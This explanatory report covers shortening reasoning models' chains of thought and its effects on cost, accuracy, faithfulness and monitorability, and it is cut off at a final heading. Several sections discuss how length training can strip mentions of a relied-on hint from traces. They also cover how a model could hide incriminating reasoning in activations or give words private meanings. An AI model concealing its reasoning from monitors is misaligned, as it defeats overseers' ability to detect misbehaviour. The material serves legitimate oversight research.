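# Shortening the Chain of Thought of Reasoning Models: Effects on Accuracy, Faithfulness and Hidden Computation

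## Long reasoning traces and the reasons for shortening them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT) or the reasoning trace. It often runs to thousands of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, and developers have found many ways to shorten it. A shorter trace costs less, but it may also make the model less accurate or leave readers knowing less about where the answer came from. Either can happen without the other.

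### How a model writes a trace

The model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the network makes one forward pass. It runs the question and everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the result as a run of thinking tokens followed by a much shorter run of answer tokens. The model generates both in the same way. The thinking tokens, or trace, help because they are part of the input to the passes that produce the answer.

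Within a pass, each layer reads a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. A model can do a piece of work in the text, which anyone can read, or in the residual stream, which people cannot read directly. A long calculation may not fit in one pass because the number of layers is limited. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there.

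### Why training makes traces longer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how traces grow. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring text more probable. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the trace between the right tags, with no reward or penalty for length.

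For each question, the model wrote 16 rollouts, which are complete attempts with a trace and an answer. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then computed each rollout's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a correct rollout gets the same +1.73, including tokens in detours and second checks. If rollouts with second checks are correct more often, training makes second checks more common.

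R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200 the developers raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Teams that repeated the work had similar results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, describes one project that raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved with each increase.

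Some of the growth may not be useful, though. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this bias makes wrong answers much longer, and that people then mistake the added length for a sign of learning to reason. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, agree that the bias exists but think it matters little in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel. They say length also grows when longer answers earn the reward more often, which depends on the training problems. Yet in one of their own experiments, changing only the loss function, from GRPO to a related one called GSPO, made responses shrink instead of grow. Some of the length of a trained trace may therefore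 be a side effect of the loss function, and a developer could hope to cut that part without losing anything useful.

The growth also seems to depend on training with answers that a program can check. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on long free-form answers without such a check shrank the traces to about 10 tokens, and they never returned to their earlier length.

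### What the length costs

Users pay for the trace whether or not they read it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, reports that Anthropic counts and bills thinking tokens separately from the answer, and that OpenAI offers low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort. Users cannot turn thinking off in Google's Pro models.

Long reasoning traces are slow to produce because a model generates tokens one at a time. The recommendation system in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) generated about 2,840 reasoning tokens per sample. Replacing them with 10 "latent" tokens, vectors that stand in for the written reasoning, cut total processing time by 71%.

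Long traces also take up memory. The software stores vectors for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each later token. This KV cache (for "keys" and "values") grows in proportion to the length of the trace, as *Crystal-KV* (2026) notes, and it limits how many requests one chip can serve at once. In *ReasonAlloc* (2026), a graphics card with 24 GB of memory could run four 8,000-token generations of a small model at once, but only two 16,000-token generations.

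The computation needed to generate a reasoning trace grows faster than the trace's length. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) estimates that generating T tokens after a prompt of S tokens takes on the order of T(S+T) computation, because each new token must attend to all earlier ones. With a 500-token prompt, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens multiplies that figure by 3.8. Measured savings are smaller because attention is only part of the computation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) reports that halving a sequence from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens cut delay by about 40% and energy use by about 35% on an Nvidia A100 chip.

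### The study that named overthinking

Some of the tokens in a long reasoning trace don't help, a problem that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) call "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. To measure it, they tested two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems from elementary school (ASDIV), grade school (GSM8K) and high-school competitions (MATH500). They used another language model to split each response into "solutions", stretches that each arrive at an explicit answer.

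When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. Later solutions included counting objects, subtracting to check, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. On this question, reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models.

The team measured such waste with what it called outcome efficiency, the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total number in the response. A response that never reaches a correct answer scores zero. The response to the sum above scores 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ averaged 41.9% on ASDIV and 52.3% on MATH500. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Easy problems led to more repetition than hard ones. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and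 3.0 on the two hardest, although hard problems still took more tokens in total.

The measure relies on hindsight. A check can be called wasteful only once the answer is known to be right, which it is not when the model first reaches it. The study's attempt at a remedy supports this point. The team sampled ten responses to each training problem, trimmed correct ones, and trained QwQ to prefer the trimmed versions to the longest. When they kept only the text up to the first correct answer, responses on MATH500 fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept one further solution as a check, responses came to 1,331 tokens and accuracy to 92.8%. Nearly half the text could therefore be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing the last check as well lowered accuracy further. On AIME 2024, the milder trimming cut tokens by 46% and accuracy from 46.7%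 to 43.3%, but that difference is one problem in 30, too small to support a conclusion.

These figures are for 2024 models on mathematics and are now out of date. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) examined the same question in other domains.

Developers can shorten reasoning traces by changing the model's activations, restricting its text or retraining its weights. Azizi and colleagues change the activations by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction in the residual stream, which makes terse text more probable as the model writes. Developers can also leave the network unchanged and ask for brevity, set a thinking budget (a limit on tokens), or stop the trace once the model seems confident. Retraining can use a length penalty, which gives longer rollouts less reward. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) adds routing, which sends some questions to a different model.

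### What a trace can get wrong

Accuracy is the usual test of a shortened trace, but people also want traces for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers have a chance to spot an intent to misbehave when a model reasons in human language, and that this chance may be fragile. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

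Faithfulness and monitorability describe how well a trace serves this purpose. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability, in OpenAI's definition, is a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses the word more broadly, for how well one can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence.

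The other two terms come from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. It grades only traces from hard problems that the tested model solved, because on an easy problem the trace may be an explanation made up after the model had reached its answer. Across five models, full-length traces averaged 95% to 99% of the maximum score for coverage and 97% to nearly 100% for legibility.

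An invented example shows how one of these properties can fail while the others hold. A model must work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and travels for 95 minutes. A note under the question reads: "Teacher's answer: 16:25." An overseer wants to know whether the model relied on the note. The trace reads: "The note gives 16:25, but I will work it out. 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:50 plus 1 hour is 15:50, and 35 minutes more is 16:25." Suppose the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The example then has all of the properties, and each change below removes only one.

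| Change | What fails | Why the other four hold |
|---|---|---|
| The last sum comes out as 16:15, and the model answers 16:15 | Accuracy | The text shows the real path to a wrong answer |
| The model writes the same trace in Base64, a computer encoding | Legibility | All the steps are there, and a monitoring program can decode them |
| The trace ends after "I will work it out", and the answer 16:25 follows | Coverage | The little that remains is true, readable and enough to settle the question about the note |
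| The network in fact added 100 minutes and took off 5 | Faithfulness | The written sum is complete and correct, and the model still did not rely on the note |
| The overseer uses a filter that flags any trace containing the word "note" | Monitorability | The trace is as good as before; the monitor is too crude for it |

The last row belongs in the table because OpenAI treats monitorability as depending on the monitor as well as the model. The failures often occur together. For example, a trace that omits the step where the model copied the teacher's answer fails on faithfulness and usually on monitorability too.

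### The hint test

Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a chain of reasoning. The hint test instead adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, when they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models whose traces never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by a different Chen and colleagues, turned the idea into a test with six kinds of hint. Young ran a version of this test on 12 open models.

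1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed, and changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the count from step 4 divided by the count from step 3. If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 26 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 26/40, or 65%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions because the hint had no visible effect on them.

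By Young's account, the 2025 study found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but he worded the hints more explicitly and judged acknowledgment more loosely, and the model behind the service he used may have changed. Two methods of grading the same 10,276 switched answers in his study gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The rate varied even more with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of cases when it was presented as their own earlier answer, and in 79.4% when it was presented as an answer key obtained without authorisation. A single rate therefore means little on its own. The test is much better for comparing two versions of a model under the same hints and the same judge, which is what a study of shortening needs.

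Evidence on whether longer traces are more faithful is mixed. The 2025 study found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones. Young found no consistent pattern across 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and scored 84.9% for faithfulness, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote 3,818 and scored 56.9%. OpenAI varied its models' reasoning effort and found that longer traces were easier to monitor. The OpenAI comparison is the closest to shortening because it varies length within a model, whereas differences between models may have many causes.

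### Three things that may happen when a trace shrinks

The simplest possibility is that shortening removes only redundant text. If the model in the train example had added up the times twice, removing the second sum would change neither the answer nor its explanation. Much of what Chen, Xu and colleagues trimmed seems to have been redundant in this way.

The cut may instead remove a step that the model needed. The model no longer writes 15:50, so it loses track of the calculation and answers 16:15. Accuracy falls, and anyone who tests the shortened model on hard enough problems will notice.

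The remaining possibility is that the model stops writing out the sum but still does it inside the forward passes, and answers 16:25. Accuracy then holds while coverage falls, and on a chart of accuracy against tokens the model looks the same as one that has only stopped repeating itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect more of this, because it reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without a written trace, and that some architecture changes help too.

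## Theory: how short a written trace can be

Whether a model can do a sum without writing out the steps depends on how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives some limits on that number.

### Dependent steps and the layers of a network

Suppose a prompt lists, in scrambled order, who reports to whom in a company, and asks who is 12 levels above Ana. To find the third manager, the model needs the name of the second. An attention head (a part of a layer that fetches information from other positions in the text) can find the line about a given person, but only after an earlier layer has identified that person. Each lookup therefore has to happen in a later layer than the one before it, and the number of layers is fixed.

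If the model can resolve 3 lookups per pass, the first pass reaches the third manager, and the model writes that name down. The next pass starts from that name and can reach the sixth. The model writes the sixth and ninth names in the same way, making 3 intermediate results, and a fourth pass produces the answer. A model that resolves 6 lookups per pass has to write only the sixth name. In general, a chain of n lookups at k per pass takes ⌈n/k⌉ − 1 intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up.

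The better model's trace is a third as long and no less accurate, and the difference doesn't come from cutting repetition. A shorter trace can therefore be a sign of a stronger forward pass. An overseer reading the shorter trace also sees only one of the 11 people between Ana and the answer, instead of three.

Some tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence can be done in far fewer rounds of parallel work. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, are good at parallel computation, so theorists look for tasks that nobody can shorten in this way.

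### What theorists have proved

Theorists usually compare a transformer to a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, if a gate may take any number of inputs and some gates compute a majority vote. A longer prompt makes such a circuit wider but no deeper. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC⁰.

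A transformer can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of constant size can solve both mathematical tasks they studied if it writes out the derivation. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length adds more on sequential problems. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between writing 10 tokens and writing 1,000. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This assumes "log precision",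 meaning that the network stores its numbers with a few more bits as the prompt gets longer.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a constant number of bits instead. Without a trace, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Intuitively, the model writes down the value of one gate per token.

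All three papers show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead proves limits that hold for every log-precision transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. If a model's trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler tokens, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't carry results from one pass to the next.

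The team's test task was to multiply a list of elements of A₅, a group of 60 permutations. Small transformers that wrote down the running product solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the team erased the trace. Models trained without a trace did well only on short lists. With more layers they could handle longer ones, as the example of the managers suggests.

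Much of this rests on conjecture. Nobody has proved that constant-depth circuits can't multiply in A₅, though this would follow if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe. Circuits in NC¹ may get deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of a related statement about algebraic circuits, but Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

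One limit needs no conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a 2024 theorem, by yet another Chen and colleagues, about chains of dependent function applications, which are much like the lookups above. A transformer with L layers cannot do a chain of L of them if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the bits of precision and n the length of the prompt. Take 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits, which makes the left side 65,536. Even with a single layer, the right side is only the sixteenth root of n, so the theorem applies to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. It establishes that the bottleneck is real, but not that any actual prompt runs into it.

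Theorists know even less about how long a trace has to be for a given problem. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists the few known lower bounds, which apply to transformers with "unique hard attention", where each head reads from just one position. These transformers need a number of written steps proportional to the input's length to compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), multiply or find a median. The bounds may not carry over to real models, because real attention heads blend many positions and TC⁰ circuits can compute parity.

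### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for minimum lengths by experiment. They gave mathematics questions to conventional models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under 31 different prompts. Some asked for concision, some for only numbers or equations, and some set word limits. Their hypothesis is that each question i has a "token complexity" τ for a given model π, and that the model answers correctly exactly when its text is at least that long:

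correct if and only if length ≥ τ(i, π).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one competition question correctly when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and incorrectly when it wrote fewer, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts. Across models and benchmarks, the best length threshold for each question predicted whether an answer was right with 90% to 97% accuracy.

These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because the team fitted each threshold to the same answers it used to score it, and a question that a model always or never gets right fits perfectly. The team also restricts the claim to reasonable traces, since 100 tokens of blank space would not help, and He and colleagues' theorem gives a reason for that restriction. Still, style mattered surprisingly little. Traces in broken grammar or in Chinese led to about the same accuracy as ordinary traces of the same length.

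As defined, token complexity depends on the model as well as the task, although the abstract calls it "intrinsic" to the task. In the example of the managers, the threshold is three names for one model and one name for the other. Token complexity is also well below the length models write when asked to be brief. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could in principle have cut its average on MATH-500 from 635 tokens to 172 by using only the tokens each question needed. Asking it to be concise reduced the average to 505.

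### Why accuracy might peak at an intermediate length

Under the token complexity hypothesis, extra length wastes tokens but doesn't reduce accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that too much length lowers accuracy. In their experiments and their theoretical model, accuracy rises with the number of steps and then falls. The best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. The two studies may have covered different ranges of length, because Lee and colleagues mostly asked for less text than usual and so had little chance to see a decline.

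*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) describes Wu and colleagues' explanation as a trade-off between errors that accumulate over many steps and the difficulty of each step. Invented numbers for the 12 lookups show how this trade-off produces a peak in accuracy. Each step carries a 2% risk of a slip, such as miscopying a name, plus a risk equal to the square of the number of lookups in the step times 0.2% for a weaker model or 0.05% for a stronger one. The table gives the chance that every step is right, counting the answer as the last step.

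| Steps | Lookups per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 69% | 91% |
| 2 | 6 | 82% | 93% |
| 3 | 4 | 85% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 6 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 12 | 1 | 77% | 78% |

The weaker model does best with four steps and the stronger one with two. But this result depends heavily on the squared term. If the added risk were 1 percentage point per lookup, a single step would be best and the peak would vanish. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* similarly criticizes Wu and colleagues' model for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. The paper's own derivation also yields an optimal length, which falls as a model's internal states capture more of the task's structure.

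*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a theory of underfitting and overfitting. In its experiments, the best length rose steadily from grade-school problems through five levels of competition problems, and larger models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families settled on shorter traces. Several reinforcement learning algorithms ended up at a similar length for a given task and model. Three different theories predict the same direction for these effects, which is some reason to believe it, but none of them gives the best length for a particular model.

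### The argument that hard reasoning must pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the limit on serial computation to argue for overseeing models through their written reasoning. In a transformer, information flows up through the layers and across to later tokens, but it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. The authors think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that takes planning and concealment, would probably need such chains. People can usually read the text because models learn to write from human language.

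The paper distinguishes this necessity from propensity, a model's habit of writing out reasoning that it could have done silently. The distinction matters for shortening because cutting text the model needs makes its answers worse, so the reward for correct answers protects that text. The reward doesn't protect text written out of habit, which a length penalty can remove without reducing accuracy.

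*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much computation a model can do between readable tokens by the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that runs from one token to the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this chain has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. For the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, it has at most 4,490. These bounds count arithmetic operations, and nobody knows how to convert them into steps of reasoning such as lookups.

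The count also depends on what we treat as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the count to a model that refines a block of text over many passes instead of writing one token at a time. The bound is 608,016 if people can't read the intermediate drafts, but 23,571 if they can, which is close to the 21,235 of a comparable ordinary model. Models that reason in "latent" vectors instead of words raise the same difficulty.

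*Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges gaps in its argument. A model could give words private meanings, or write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and fewer tasks will require text as forward passes get stronger. The hint test shows how easily a decision can go unrecorded, since deciding to copy somebody's answer may take only one step, compared with perhaps ten for a sum.

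### When a trace is enough for the answer but not for a monitor

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24 and includes a note that a colleague got 408. In one rollout the model writes: "The note gives 408, so I will take that as my answer and just check it. 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68." This trace is 30 tokens long, counting every word, number and symbol as a token. In another rollout the model writes only "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68.", which is 12 tokens. Suppose the model answers 408 and relies on the note both times. A reader can still work out the answer from the shorter trace, but can't tell from it that the note played a part.

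Now let the reward be 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.01 per token. The longer trace gets 0.70 and the shorter one 0.88. If GRPO compares just these two rollouts, their advantages are −1 and +1, so training makes the text about the note less likely. This happens even though the developer never penalised honesty about hints, because that text added 18 tokens without helping the answer.

Conditional mutual information measures what such training removes. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the fact a monitor wants to know, here whether the model relied on the note. The conditional mutual information is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the prompt:

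I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the model relies on the note in half of its rollouts and always answers 408. If it mentions the note exactly when it relied on it, the trace carries 1 bit about Y and a monitor can always be right. If length training halves the mentions, the information falls to 0.31 bits and the best possible monitor is right 75% of the time. If the model always writes the 12-token version, the information is zero and the monitor can do no better than chance. Accuracy on the multiplication is 100% in all three cases.

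Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that the trace can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), with information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). At 0.02 units, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. They also consider facts that one could read off the model's output O, such as whether its code cheats on a test, and split up the information that the trace carries about the output:

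I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

If the model needs its trace to produce the output, the left side is above zero. But all of that information may be in the last term, which covers everything about the output except what the monitor is looking for. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a trace the model needs can still be useless to the monitor. Reliance on a hint is an even harder case, since the output may be the same whether or not the model used the hint.

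Real monitors do worse than ideal ones because they may misunderstand the trace, or understand it and still misjudge the behaviour. Better monitors can reduce both kinds of error, but they can't recover information the model left out of the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls missing information the most acute of these problems and, like Anwar and colleagues, tries to solve it by training the model instead of the monitor.

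### What theory cannot settle about trained models

The limits on a single pass are asymptotic. The theorems by He and colleagues hold for all sufficiently long inputs, but they don't give the length at which they begin to apply to a network with dozens of layers, and a 200-token examination question may well be too short. Theory also can't establish how much of a pass's capacity a trained model uses, or whether a given sentence it writes is necessary for reaching the answer.

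This makes a shortened trace hard to interpret. If a model's trace for the 12 managers shrinks from three names to one while its answers stay correct, we can calculate that some pass now covers at least six lookups, unless the model does them in parallel. Nobody knows how many dependent steps a competition math problem needs, so researchers can't do the same calculation there and have to measure what the model can do without writing.

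## Steering activations from verbose to concise reasoning

Azizi and colleagues recorded the residual stream after long, wordy traces and after short, mathematical ones, and found that the recorded vectors fall into two separate groups. Their method, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), steers a model towards terse text by shifting its activations from the wordy group towards the terse one.

### Building and adding the vector

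The team first collected two traces for each of 50 questions from a benchmark. The model to be steered wrote a verbose trace in response to an ordinary prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a concise one after being told to use little English and as much mathematics as possible.

One question asks for the sum of −3x² + x − 4, −5x² + 3x − 8 and 5x² + 5x + 1. In the 603-token verbose trace, the model describes each step before taking it, adds the coefficients, and then double-checks by adding them all again. GPT-4o's 251-token trace has one line each for the x² terms, the x terms and the constants, followed by the answer, −3x² + 9x − 11.

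The team then ran the model on each question followed by each trace, and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token. The steering vector v is the average difference between the recordings:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(qᵢ + sᵢ) − h(qᵢ + lᵢ)].

Here h is the recorded vector, qᵢ a question, sᵢ its short trace, lᵢ its long trace, and N the number of questions. When the model later answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of v at the same layer for every token the model generates:

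h ← h + γv.

γ (gamma) sets the strength of the steering. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two-dimensional vectors with made-up values are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | After the verbose trace | After the concise trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 4) | (−2, 3) |
| Question 2 | (6, 2) | (2, 7) | (−4, 5) |
| Average | | | v = (−3, 4) |

Suppose the model has just finished a step on a new question and its state is (3, 2). Only two words can come next, and the state gives their scores, 3 for "Wait" and 2 for "So". The probability of "Wait" is then e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. Steering with γ = 0.2 adds (−0.6, 0.8), which makes the state (2.4, 2.8) and lowers the probability of "Wait" to 40%, so the model is now more likely to go on than to check its work.

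### Choosing the strength

If γ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Azizi and colleagues choose it by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With P as the model's ordinary probabilities for the next token and Q as its probabilities under steering, they require

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) ≤ 0.001.

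In the example, γ = 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.22, more than 200 times the limit.

To find a γ that meets the limit, the team needs two quantities. One is a, the distance that the scores of all possible next tokens move per unit of γ. The other is L, which limits how quickly that rate can change as the state moves. The scores then move by at most γa + ½Lγ², and the divergence is at most a quarter of the square of that distance:

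KL ≤ ¼(γa + ½Lγ²)².

The team drops the smallest term of the expanded square, solves for γ, and shrinks the result slightly to compensate. If L is zero, γ = 2√0.001/a, or about 0.063/a. In the example, a is the length of (−3, 4), which is 5, so γ is 0.0126. Steering at that strength lowers the probability of "Wait" only from 73.1% to 71.3%.

The limit applies to each token separately. Divergences add up along a text, so 1,000 tokens at the limit can reach a total of 1 nat, the natural unit of information. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 1 nat allows the probability of any event, such as a correct final answer, to change by up to 71 percentage points. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved. A limit strict enough to guarantee this would also keep the method from working, because a model whose whole texts had almost the same probabilities as before would write texts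 of almost the same length.

Even the limit for a single token is approximate. The team estimates *a* as the median over 50 recorded states, so about half of those states respond more strongly than the formula assumes. The derivation also ignores the effect of steering on earlier tokens, which later tokens attend to.

An experiment supports the choice of γ better than the proof does. The team raised γ from 0 to 0.5 in a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500. Traces shortened with little loss of accuracy up to a certain strength, beyond which accuracy fell sharply. The value calculated from the formula, 0.275, was close to that point. This suggests that the formula finds a useful strength but leaves little margin before accuracy drops.

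### Lengths and accuracies

Azizi and colleagues tested ASC on QwQ-32B and on two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The arrows show the change from ordinary generation to steering.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 3,984 → 1,543 | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6% → 88.6% | 1,080 → 536 | 50% |
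| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 3,554 → 2,353 | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1% → 89.3% | 2,610 → 850 | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 4,508 → 2,222 | 51% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% → 96.4% | 1,530 → 830 | 46% |

The 67% in the paper's abstract is the best of these six results. The paper's text gives a 61.2% reduction for the Llama model, but in the results table that figure belongs to the Qwen model on MATH500. According to the abstract, an 8B model ran 2.73 times faster on MATH500, which is hard to reconcile with traces that were only 1.5 times shorter.

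Accuracy hardly changed, and QwQ's gain of 0.4 points amounts to two of the 500 problems. But a score near 89% on MATH500 has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so a real loss of a point or two could have gone undetected.

On easy questions, a prompt shortened the reasoning almost as much as steering did. With Chain of Draft, which asks for at most five words per step, the Qwen model used 550 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 536 with steering. Steering had a clearer advantage on MATH500, where QwQ used 2,222 tokens with steering and 3,400 with the prompt.

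### What the vector captures

The calibration pairs differ in more than length. The long traces are mostly English, the short ones are mostly notation, and different models wrote the two kinds. All these differences go into v, and any of them could produce the two groups in the residual stream. It's also unclear what the last token represents. The team computes v from the model's states at the end of finished traces, then adds it while the model is still in the middle of one.

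*Steer2Edit* (2026) removes the difference in authorship by comparing the shortest 5% of the steered model's own traces with the longest 5%. But short traces probably come from easier questions, so the resulting vector may mix length with difficulty.

Azizi and colleagues also drew their calibration questions from the benchmarks they tested on, and the 50 questions they used make up a tenth of MATH500. This probably made little difference, because a vector from GSM8K shortened the Qwen model's MATH500 traces to 1,631 tokens at 88.8% accuracy, almost as well as the vector from MATH500. The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The team takes this as evidence that verbosity is one direction common to many tasks. But GPT-4o wrote the short traces in both sets, so its style could also explain some of the similarity.

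In the July 2026 version of the paper, Azizi and colleagues learn the vector from 100 pairs by optimisation instead of using the average difference. The objective corrects for the traces' length, and a KL limit applies during the optimisation. They report reductions of up to 69.4% across five benchmarks, including one in programming, with accuracy maintained.

### Replacing the fixed shift

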